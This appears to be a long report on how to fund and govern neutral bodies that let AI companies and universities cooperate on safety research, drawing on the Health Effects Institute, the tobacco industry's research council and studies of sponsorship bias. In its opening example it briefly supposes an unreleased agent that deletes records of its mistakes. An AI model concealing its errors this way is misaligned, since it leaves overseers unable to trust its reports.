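Confidentiality can matter before research starts, because rivals may learn what a company is working on from the questions it asks. The Structural Genomics Consortium found a way round this problem. It brings together drug companies, public funders and university scientists to work out the three-dimensional shapes of medically important proteins. Knowing a protein's shape can help a company design a drug that acts on it, but a company that publicly asks for a particular shape reveals its plans.

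Perkmann and Schildt studied how the consortium dealt with this. Drug companies nominated proteins in confidence, and the consortium merged their nominations into one list. This let the companies tell the intermediary what they needed without telling each other, which Perkmann and Schildt call "mediated revealing". The consortium's scientists then did the research and released the results to everyone, without patents. Perkmann and Schildt also found that the consortium made industry's questions more attractive to academics by letting the scientists pursue their own goals in the same work.

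An AI safety body could merge companies' questions in a similar way:

1. Three companies, A, B and C, each nominate four questions in confidence. Company A has noticed that an unreleased agent sometimes deletes records of its mistakes. It doesn't describe this, but asks when agents in general conceal their errors.
2. The intermediary's staff remove clues such as product names and unusual wording. They find that two of A's questions match two of C's, so the 12 nominations become 10 questions.
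3. University researchers add 10 questions of their own, written in the same format.
4. The intermediary publishes the list of 20 in random order, without saying who asked what.
5. A committee on which the companies have no majority chooses the projects, and research groups apply to carry them out.
6. The groups release their methods and results to everyone at once, apart from details that would help an attacker.

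The university questions add ideas and also make it harder to tell which company asked what. Company B can cross its own four questions off the list, which leaves 16. Four of these came from A, so if B has no other clues, the chance that A asked any particular one is 4/16, or 25%. Without the university questions, only six would be left, and the chance would be 4/6, or 67%.

The comparison with drug research is limited because a finding about one AI model may not apply to another, whereas a protein has the same shape whichever company asks about it. Some projects would therefore still need access to several companies' models. A company may also nominate a question because of a dangerous incident, and doing so anonymously shouldn't excuse it from reporting what happened. Perkmann and Schildt studied a single, successful consortium, so they can't show how often companies would refuse to take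 part or would nominate only questions with comfortable answers. Including questions from universities gives some protection against such selective nominations, as long as companies can't remove them.

### Who owns what

University research contracts usually distinguish between *background*, which each side brings to the project, and *results*, which the project produces. Each side keeps its background and lets the other use it for the project. The Lambert toolkit, a set of British model contracts, ranges from versions in which the university owns the results and the company gets a licence to one in which the company owns all of them and the university can't publish without permission. In the United States, a university normally owns what its employees invent, and the sponsor gets a limited time to negotiate a licence.

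Patents are one reason companies ask to delay papers. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before applying generally loses the right to a patent, while American law allows a year after publication to apply. Contracts therefore often let the company hold a paper back for another 60 or 90 days while lawyers file an application. If the parties agree from the start not to seek patents, as the Structural Genomics Consortium did, the company can't ask for a delay on these grounds. Safety research rarely depends on patents, so a university would usually lose little by agreeing to this.

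Ownership of other things can matter a lot more. The following division is a reasonable starting point for negotiations.

| Item | Owner | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model and usage records | Company | Use of them for the agreed research |
| Test questions that the researchers wrote | University or intermediary | The scores, and the questions only if the researchers agree |
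| Software for running the tests | University or intermediary, under an open-source licence | The same rights as everyone else |
| A version of the company's model that the researchers trained further | Company | A promise to preserve it for a fixed time so that others can check the results |
| The model's answers during the tests | Either, if the contract is clear | Researchers can keep a secure copy and publish extracts, subject to redactions |
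| The paper and thesis | Their authors or publisher | The company can read and share them like anyone else |

If the company owns the model's answers and can demand their deletion when the project ends, the student may be unable to defend her paper after publishing it. Someone could accuse her a year later of misreading the answers, and only the company could check. The intermediary should keep a sealed copy for several years and let an independent expert examine it if a dispute arises.

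An intermediary should also refuse to give one company an exclusive licence to a safety tool, even though a university's licensing office would be tempted by a large offer. If one company had exclusive use of a method of detecting when a model is lying, for example, the method would protect only that company's users. The other companies could reasonably ask why they had lent their models and engineers to help develop it.

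## Paying for and governing the body so that no side controls it

Suppose the professor's student publishes a paper that embarrasses the company whose model she studied. Her contract protected her right to publish. But if the company provides half of the intermediary's budget, or appoints most of its board, it can still stop the intermediary from approving another study like hers.

The neutrality test has to cover money and appointments as well as contracts. A side that pays most of the bills can close the body by withdrawing, and one that fills most of the board seats can choose the research agenda and hire a director who avoids trouble. Even a side with a minority of both may have a veto that is easy to miss in the voting rules.

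### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known body to have dealt with this problem is the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which funds research on air pollution and health. Its *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) traces HEI's founding in 1980 to a need among government, industry and others for impartial science on vehicle emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the car makers, and neither had much reason to trust research the other had paid for.

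The EPA and the worldwide motor vehicle industry agreed to share the cost of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). *HEI Sponsors* describes "balanced funding" from the two, with other organisations supporting particular projects. HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate scandal, so it would have been hard to accuse him of serving either the government or the car makers.

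The sponsors have little control over an individual study, which goes through five steps:

1. A Research Committee asks the sponsors and others about priorities, then decides on an area of research.
2. HEI publishes an open call for applications.
3. A temporary panel checks the scientific quality of the applications. The Research Committee then considers their merit and how they would fit together.
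4. The board makes the final decision on the studies that the committee recommends.
5. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the finished work. HEI publishes its commentary with the researchers' report.

The second committee exists because people who chose a study and oversaw it for three years will naturally want it to look good. The funds described earlier use reviewers to pick projects, but none is known to have a separate committee that criticises the results in public.

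The board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has the final say on who joins either committee, and must ensure that candidates disclose their conflicts of interest and that these are manageable. HEI does let sponsors' employees join groups that advise on subjects such as new fuels, as long as those groups don't select, oversee or review studies. An AI safety body could apply the same rule to company engineers.

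The Health Effects Institute's *Board of Directors* includes a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, professors of medicine and public health, and a partner at an asset management firm. They have had long careers and presumably have many connections, but none of them is there to represent the EPA or a car maker.

By its own count, the Health Effects Institute has funded more than 390 projects and published more than 275 comprehensive reports. It has also used the same design for an affiliate, HEI Energy, which studies oil and gas development. HEI Energy has government and industry sponsors, separate research and review committees, and a rule that bars sponsors from selecting, overseeing or evaluating research.

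### Checking the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest test came from two studies it hadn't funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 a study of more than 500,000 people enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference between its most and least polluted cities.

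The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality, and it asked HEI to organise an independent check.

HEI appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got the confidential records, compared samples of them with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the published calculations. It then tried other statistical models and added factors that might explain the deaths better than fine particles did, such as income, climate and other pollutants.

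In 2000 the team reported differences in death rates of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original results. It found a few mistakes in the data, none of which mattered much. It also found things the first researchers hadn't emphasised. The link with pollution was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide seemed to explain some of the deaths as well.

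About half of HEI's core funding came from companies with an obvious reason to want a different result, so the result is good evidence that sponsors didn't control this study. But it is only one case, and it was under national scrutiny.

An AI safety body could copy the procedure. If a company reports that its model almost never deceives users but says the records are too private to publish, the body could choose a team to repeat the analysis in a secure room. The public would then not have to rely on the company's word for the result, even though the records stayed private.

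### What HEI's structure doesn't solve

The reanalysis didn't end the political argument. Critics in Congress kept demanding the raw data for years, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to limit its use of studies whose data weren't public. It adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, but a court threw it out within weeks. Some of the critics had a fair scientific point, since reanalyzing old data can't correct for factors that nobody measured, but opponents who dislike a conclusion can always ask for another check.

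People who want stricter rules have the opposite worry, that a body half funded by industry will keep calling for more research. In 1999 an HEI panel decided that studies of workers exposed to diesel exhaust were too weak to use in calculating how much the exhaust raised the risk of lung cancer. That decision suited engine makers, and it was 2015 before a second panel found newer studies good enough. The first panel may well have been right about the evidence, but the delay shows why such a body should say what evidence would change its conclusion and try to fund it.

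Separate committees also don't catch every error. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated the results of a large HEI study of daily deaths. The corrected effect was roughly half to two thirds of the original. The Review Committee had missed the problem, as had everyone else who used the software. HEI then reviewed and published the corrected analyses.

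HEI's biggest weakness under the neutrality test is its dependence on two payers. If they pay equal shares, either can remove half of the core budget by leaving. HEI's strategic plan of August 2025 warned that "many transitions are underway" and promised to keep budgets flexible. A month earlier, the EPA had announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which HEI lists as a sponsor. A government can therefore put a research body's income at risk even when it has no dispute with that body.

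There is no clear sign of a collapse at the Health Effects Institute, which published 17 major reports in 2025. Its website described its funding from government and industry as "balanced" in July 2025 and "joint" in February 2026, but the change in wording doesn't show that any funder cut its payments.

AI safety also lacks one of the conditions that made HEI possible. The EPA could impose expensive rules on car makers, which gave them a reason to pay for evidence the agency would accept. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models, so an AI company can choose whether to pay for half of a neutral body and can stop when the results become inconvenient.

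### Seats and votes

HEI keeps its sponsors off the board. If companies won't accept that, a founder could give each side some seats, but would then have to check the voting rules as well as the number of seats.

Suppose a board has nine members: three from companies, three from universities, one from a philanthropic funder, one from a government and an independent chair. A simple majority is five votes, so no side can pass or block anything alone. If the budget needs seven votes, the three company members can block it, and so can the three university members. A rule that someone from every side must be present is even worse, because the single government member could stop a meeting by not attending.

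Board members may also have ties to a side they don't represent. A professor who earns half her income advising an AI company, or who owns its shares, shouldn't hold a university seat. The board should ask members to disclose such ties every year and let someone other than the member decide whether a conflict is serious.

The first board is the most awkward to appoint, because the founders have to choose it before any neutral body exists. They could each name one person to a small nominating committee, which would pick the board and then disband. After that, the board should choose new members from public nominations, and members should serve fixed terms that end in different years. The board should also hire and dismiss the director without asking the donors.

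### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by contrast, came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the news agency AFP. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA on the model of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says that Hassabis called in July for a standards body with US government backing.

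The companies didn't get that backing. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The companies then decided to go ahead "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which most other accounts of the plan rely on.

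This removes much of what makes FINRA tolerable as a regulator. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and its public board members outnumber those from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its punishments. A firm that dislikes a FINRA investigation can't resign and carry on trading. SAFA's enforcement powers are still undecided, and so far nothing would stop a company from leaving.

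ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming the body's chief executive, and also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. They reportedly also considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg to run it. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The companies reportedly hadn't yet approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be in the running.

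HEI also had a famous chairman, but it had rules that kept the sponsors away from the studies. Some of SAFA's candidates could bring new conflicts of interest. The body is supposed to certify outside auditors, and METR already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI. If Barnes became an adviser, she would need to stay out of any decision about METR or its competitors.

Meta has rejected the whole approach. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company argues that each developer should take responsibility for its own products. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has called safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

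Meta would prefer not to be tested by its competitors, but it also has a reasonable complaint. SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment, and three companies would write that definition for everyone else. Developers of open models share this worry. Meta's alternative is still worse for the public, because it would leave every company to assess its own models.

Under the plan for SAFA, the companies could collectively set its agenda and could probably close it by withdrawing their money. Whether they could also block a publication would depend on a charter they haven't released. The working group hadn't decided who could join, or whether SAFA would run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

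The founders could still fix many of these problems before the body opens. The charter could give most board seats to people without ties to AI companies, require public comment on draft standards, and commit each founder to several years of payments. If the founders refuse these terms now, when they want public approval, they are unlikely to accept them later.

### A child safety institute with AI company money

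Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films and apps for families, has taken company money for a testing lab. Its Youth AI Safety Institute starts with $20 million a year, according to Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several philanthropists. The institute plans to test products that young people use, publish guides for parents, and write standards that developers can use themselves.

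Common Sense Media says that funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research, which is the right promise. The advisory board includes experts in computer science and children's health, as well as Apple's former head of AI, but it can only advise. The promise would be easier to believe if the institute published its donor agreements, each donor's share of the budget, and its rule for handling donor complaints.

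The comparison with crash tests also overlooks the funders' incentives. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs the best-known independent crash tests in the United States. Insurers lose money when people crash, so they want the tests to find dangerous cars. AI companies may want safer products for children, but a bad rating could drive away customers or appear as evidence in a lawsuit. Schools, health insurers and companies that buy AI products would be donors with better aligned incentives, if they could be persuaded to pay.

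Dismissing the institute because of its funders would be unfair. Common Sense Media had already published critical ratings of AI products and warned that AI companions pose "unacceptable risks" to young people. The most informative evidence will be how the institute rates ChatGPT and Claude compared with products whose makers gave it nothing. Donors' products might score higher because they are better, so the institute should publish enough about its methods for outsiders to repeat some of the tests.

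### Who picks the assessor?

A company with no control over an intermediary's budget can still influence the results if it chooses who examines it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised this issue while both companies were choosing their own evaluators.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it doesn't change this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal oversight team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing, so each company picks its own.

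*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". When the companies met administration officials in early December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

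Three months from signing to hiring is quick, and it favours firms that the companies already know, which isn't ideal when the point is to get an outside opinion. The auditor can report to a board committee above the engineers, but the committee's members still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

State laws go further in some ways. Tam's *United States* reports that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company can therefore choose its assessor or use none, as long as it says so.

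California has considered other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations that certify AI models and let developers choose among them. A second bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors. A list of approved assessors keeps out incompetent ones, but a company can still choose the most lenient one on it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. The choice of assessor is therefore worth settling early, because if California accepts assessors whom the companies select and pay, other states may well copy the arrangement.

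There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the method of selection matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own auditors. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

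The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. It's also much easier to recheck chimney smoke than a judgment about whether a model is hiding something. Still, an intermediary could copy most of the design by keeping a list of qualified assessors, collecting equal fees from the companies, and assigning an assessor by lot. A company could object to one name for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

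The main obstacle is that few organisations can do the work. If the list has five assessors, two of them busy and one rejected, only two remain for the lottery. An intermediary could help by training university groups as junior partners on assessments, which would also give academics access to the companies.

### Surviving the loss of a donor

A body can tell an unhappy donor to leave only if it can afford to. Suppose it spends $20 million a year and one donor pays 40% of that, or $8 million. To keep going for 18 months without this donor, it needs

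$20 million × 0.40 × 1.5 years = $12 million

in reserve. Eighteen months is long enough to finish many projects and look for other money, though not to see a new doctoral student through her degree. The body should set aside the money for students' stipends when it makes the award.

The neutrality test applies to sides, so the calculation also has to cover donors who might leave together. If three AI companies each pay 20%, none looks dominant, but a fall in the market or a new law could lead all three to stop paying in the same year.

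| Who leaves | Share of budget | Reserve for 18 months | Reserve if they must give a year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 20% | $6 million | $2 million |
| One large donor | 40% | $12 million | $4 million |
| Three companies together | 60% | $18 million | $6 million |

If a donor must give a year's notice before ending its funding, the reserve can be two thirds smaller, because the donor keeps paying for the first 12 of the 18 months. This works only if the contract is enforceable and the donor is still solvent.

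The body could also get by with a smaller reserve of $6 million if it cut its costs by $4 million a year as soon as the large donor left. But the donor could then shrink the body by leaving, and the first projects to go might be the ones the donor disliked.

Saving a $12 million reserve out of an annual budget of $20 million takes six years at $2 million a year, and the large donor has plenty of leverage during that time. The founder should therefore ask for the reserve at the start, as a separate gift that the donors can't take back, and let only the board decide when to spend it.

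### Levies, endowments, long commitments and caps

A reserve buys time, while other arrangements can make it less likely that the body will need it.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levy required by law | A company can't stop paying because of a bad result | A legislature can cut it, redirect it or let it expire |
| Levy agreed by contract | Companies share the cost by a fixed formula | A company can leave |
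| Endowment | The body no longer needs yearly donations | It needs a huge sum at the start |
| Commitments of several years | Donors can't renegotiate after every report | The pressure returns near the renewal date |
| Cap on a donor's share | The body doesn't depend on one donor | It may have to turn money away |

A levy required by law gives the body the best protection from companies. If the developers it covered had combined AI revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 0.01% would raise $20 million. The United States already pays for some medical research this way. A fee on health insurance plans provides much of the money for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares treatments. But Congress approved that fee for a limited period and had to renew it in 2019, so the institute now risks its funding if it offends politicians, rather than insurers.

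An endowment would avoid both risks, but it would have to be large. If the body spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $500 million to produce $20 million a year. Replacing only the 40% donor would take $200 million. A wealthy philanthropist could afford that, but might want to give shares in an AI company. The body should sell them promptly, because otherwise an honest report about that company could reduce the body's own income.

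Most founders will have to rely on funding commitments of three to five years. These should end in different years, so that the body never has to please all its donors at once. The agreement should also list the few reasons for which a donor can stop paying early, such as fraud, and state that an unwelcome finding isn't one of them.

Capping each donor's share can cost the body a lot of money. Suppose one company offers $10 million a year and everyone else together offers $6 million. If no donor may pay more than a quarter of the total, the body can take only $2 million from the company, and its budget falls from $16 million to $8 million. It would be better to accept the other $8 million in the first year as an unconditional gift to the reserve, and relax the cap for a few years while the body looks for more donors. Eventually, a cap should also apply to the AI companies' combined share,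 and one half, as at HEI, is a reasonable target.

These rules give the director of an honest body a chance to publish something unpopular without losing the funding that pays the staff. They don't guarantee good research. A body can have a balanced budget and expert committees and still avoid the questions that matter, as the tobacco industry's research council did for decades.

The founder also has to decide who can close the body. The consortium's rule that companies and universities must each vote for renewal would be a mistake for a body that assesses companies, because the companies could close it after an unfavorable report. The board should decide instead, after an outside review, and closing the body should require votes from more than one side. Any remaining money and confidential data should go to a successor named in advance, so that donors don't end up running the body, as happened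 when the AI Safety Fund lost its administrator.

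## How companies capture a research body, and how it shows

The tobacco industry's research council served an industry that was publicly denying what it knew about smoking. It still looked respectable by most ordinary standards, because it had eminent scientific advisers, it gave real grants to universities, and its grantees published in leading journals. A founder who judged the council only by its scientists and their papers would probably have approved of it.

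### The Council for Tobacco Research

In the early 1950s, studies linked smoking with lung cancer and cigarette sales fell. John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In January 1954 the companies ran advertisements in hundreds of newspapers promising to pay for research on smoking and health. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do this, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later.

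Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, testified for the tobacco companies in a lawsuit brought by the US government and described how the council worked. *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* is one side's account, but it is detailed. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a famous cancer researcher who had been president of the University of Michigan and run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Scientists at universities and hospitals sent in proposals, a board of scientific advisers rated them, and the director usually followed the board's advice.

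By the time the money stopped in 1999, the council had awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 lead researchers at some 300 institutions. It had spent about $317 million on research, and its grantees had published at least 6,400 papers.

The companies kept control of the organisation. For many years each cigarette maker had two seats on the board of directors, which approved the budget. Every chairman until 1991 was a retired tobacco executive. According to McAllister, the directors stayed out of choosing grants, with one exception he knew of. In 1978 they authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects were within its legally permitted activities. For several years afterwards, lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some applications.

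From 1966 to 1990 the council also administered separate funding for what it called Special Projects, which McAllister's totals leave out. The Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended these projects, the cigarette companies approved them, and lawyers then administered the work. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Kessler (2006) treated the Special Projects as part of the joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. An outsider could therefore see the council's reputable scientific board without realising that some of the money went through a different process.

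Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She imposed only minor penalties because an appeals court had restricted what she could order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In 2009, an appeals court upheld most of her ruling. The council had already dissolved in 1998, as required by a legal settlement with the state of Minnesota.

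### How honest studies helped the sponsor

Many of the council's grantees did good research, and some published results linking smoking to disease. The companies could still benefit, because an accurate study can help distract people from a more important question.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, report that most of the council's grant money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, much of it basic research on cancer. The industry also looked for projects that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. If McAllister is right that scientists rated the main grants, this account fits the Special Projects better.

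A research body can avoid a question without rejecting any proposals if few scientists propose to study it. At a meeting in 1968, an official of the US National Institutes of Health said it had received few proposals directly about smoking and health. He thought the best way to get a specific answer was to choose a qualified scientist and negotiate a contract. The council later did this for experiments in which animals inhaled smoke, but its contracts came to only about $15 million, or 5% of its research spending. In 1977 Robert Heimann, a tobacco executive, complained that contract research betrayed the council's tradition of objectivity. Whatever his motives, a company that didn't want the answer would have been more comfortable waiting for scientists to propose their own ideas.

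The grants were also good publicity. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry, described the wider strategy in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", partly by encouraging objective research. While research continued, the industry could say that scientists hadn't settled the question.

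An AI company could do something similar. If parents sued it for making teenagers dependent on its chatbot, it could pay for excellent studies of loneliness, poor sleep and family conflict. Each might find a real cause of dependence. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the bias, because it would come from having no studies on the chatbot's design. A reviewer therefore has to look at everything a body funded and what it turned down.

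Outsiders took a long time to understand what the tobacco companies had been doing. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, the first research based on the industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, four decades after the council's founding. The best evidence was in memos and lawyers' letters, which nobody outside could read until leaks and lawsuits made them public.

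### Five routes to capture

A company can influence a research body's questions, its people, what it sees and what it publishes. The researchers may also censor themselves. A body that guards against only one of these can still lose its independence through another.

Companies often get a say over research questions for good reasons. In the 1970s the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco representatives to join a group planning a less hazardous cigarette because, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the companies knew the product and would have to manufacture any new version. AI research bodies invite company engineers for the same reasons. But a cigarette maker will prefer research on safer cigarettes to research on persuading people to stop smoking. An AI company may likewise prefer discussing how to make a chatbot safer for children to asking whether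 children should use it at all.

A company that chooses the right people may not need to interfere later. Robert Hockett, the tobacco committee's associate scientific director, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. He was also a former faculty member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which made his appointment easy to defend. Companies can also cultivate people who work elsewhere. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes a Philip Morris scientist who built contacts at a research institute in Bangkok and kept one of the company's lawyers informed. After a conference there, he wrote that it was an excellent place to form relationships with Thai scientists that might be useful later.

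A company that has access to a research body can influence it without choosing its members. When the US Institute of Medicine examined supposedly less harmful tobacco products, Philip Morris argued that the expert committee should hear from everyone involved, and the committee agreed. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* describes how the companies then presented carefully prepared messages and were satisfied with the final report. An assessor who learns about an AI model mainly from the company's presentations is open to the same influence. This is a milder form of what Michael Wagner, the observer of Facebook's election studies, called "independence by permission".

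A company can suppress a paper by using a contractual right to stop it or by taking months to approve it. It can also suppress findings while researchers are still writing. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams about research on certain topics. Academics who write papers with company researchers may end up following the same instructions, even if they don't receive them directly.

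Self-censorship is the hardest form of capture to detect, because a researcher who drops an idea leaves no record of it. A company may need to punish someone only once to deter others. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, and Imperial Tobacco retaliated by ending its funding for the law faculty's annual conference. In AI, concern about outsiders' future access influenced how METR and Redwood Research wrote their report on the Hugging Face breach. A cap on each donor's share of the budget can make researchers less afraid of losing money, but they would still have reason to fear losing access.

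### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best evidence on sponsorship bias comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of studies of drugs and medical devices. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding.

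| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 papers covering 2,923 studies |
| The conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 papers covering 4,583 studies |

A relative risk of 1.27 means that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that it worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The gap was slightly larger for conclusions than for results. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often than independent studies' conclusions did, though this was checked in only a few papers.

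Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and better on one, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore think sponsorship introduces a bias that the usual checks miss. For instance, a company can run a careful trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

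The review can't show how much of the gap comes from such choices. Companies may also sponsor trials of better drugs, because they have studied the drugs for years and don't want to pay for a trial that will fail. An average over thousands of studies also can't show that any one study is biased.

The figures are even harder to apply to AI safety. A drug trial usually tests whether a product works, and the sponsor wants a positive result. If a study finds that a model can help design a virus, the company may worry about new restrictions, or it may welcome the evidence of its model's capability. Still, the medical evidence is a good reason not to assume that peer review and competent methods will prevent sponsorship bias.

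### Company money in computer science

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to find out how many academics have financial ties to technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked for broader ties, including having worked for one of the companies or received money from one as a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher.

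For many professors, they couldn't find enough information to decide whether there was a tie. The table gives the published percentages, which leave those professors out, and what the percentages would be if none of them had a tie.

| | Where the answer is known | If every unknown is a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 77 of 267 (29%) |
| Direct funding, authors of at least one AI ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 19 of 49 (39%) |
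| Any tie, all professors | 125 of 148 (84%) | 125 of 267 (47%) |
| Any tie, authors of at least one AI ethics paper | 32 of 33 (97%) | 32 of 49 (65%) |

The 97% figure includes people who had one internship many years ago. Professors who have won company awards may also be more likely to publish a detailed CV, which would make the figures in the first column too high. Even so, ties were clearly common at these four universities by 2020. Such ties may be less common at universities with less famous computer science departments.

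Companies seem to have been paying for AI research generally rather than singling out people who study ethics. Among all the professors working on AI whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct company funding, the same share as among ethics authors.

The study also found company ties where academics set the agenda. Of 17 opinion and perspective articles in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society, 10 had an author with a company tie. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked at one of the companies. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which had four heads of AI from big banks.

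Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what professors with and without ties to the companies wrote, so they can't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. They say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence academics, and they suggest that a shared way of thinking about ethics could have the same effect without the companies intending it. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to doubt research. It dismissed a non-profit critic's work because one of the critic's funders was Oracle, which had an interest in harming Google.

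The comparison with tobacco has several weaknesses, some of which Abdalla and Abdalla admit. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, while cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended. It is also much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy than that smoking has killed someone. And researchers could buy cigarettes and study them independently, but they often can't study AI systems without a company's cooperation.

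AI companies also talk openly about some of the dangers of their products, even catastrophic ones, whereas the tobacco companies hid theirs. No court case has yet exposed an AI company's private files on academic funding, as the tobacco cases did with the tobacco companies' files, so nobody can fairly assume that the two would look the same.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a strong negative reaction, which helped colleagues take conflicts of interest seriously. That reaction may make the analogy more persuasive, but it doesn't make it more accurate. The tobacco case is more useful as a list of things to check than as a prediction of how AI companies will behave.

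### Hidden ties and missing topics

The more recent *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, found that about half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. The papers did not disclose most of these ties. Reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties, and a fairly small group of scientists who had long relationships with industry accounted for much of the pattern.

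Research with industry ties also tended to focus less on features that affect a whole platform. Companies may have steered researchers away from the subject, or they may have preferred to work with people who were already interested in something else, and outsiders can hardly study platform-wide features without a company's help. Either way, readers can't take the ties into account if they don't know about them.

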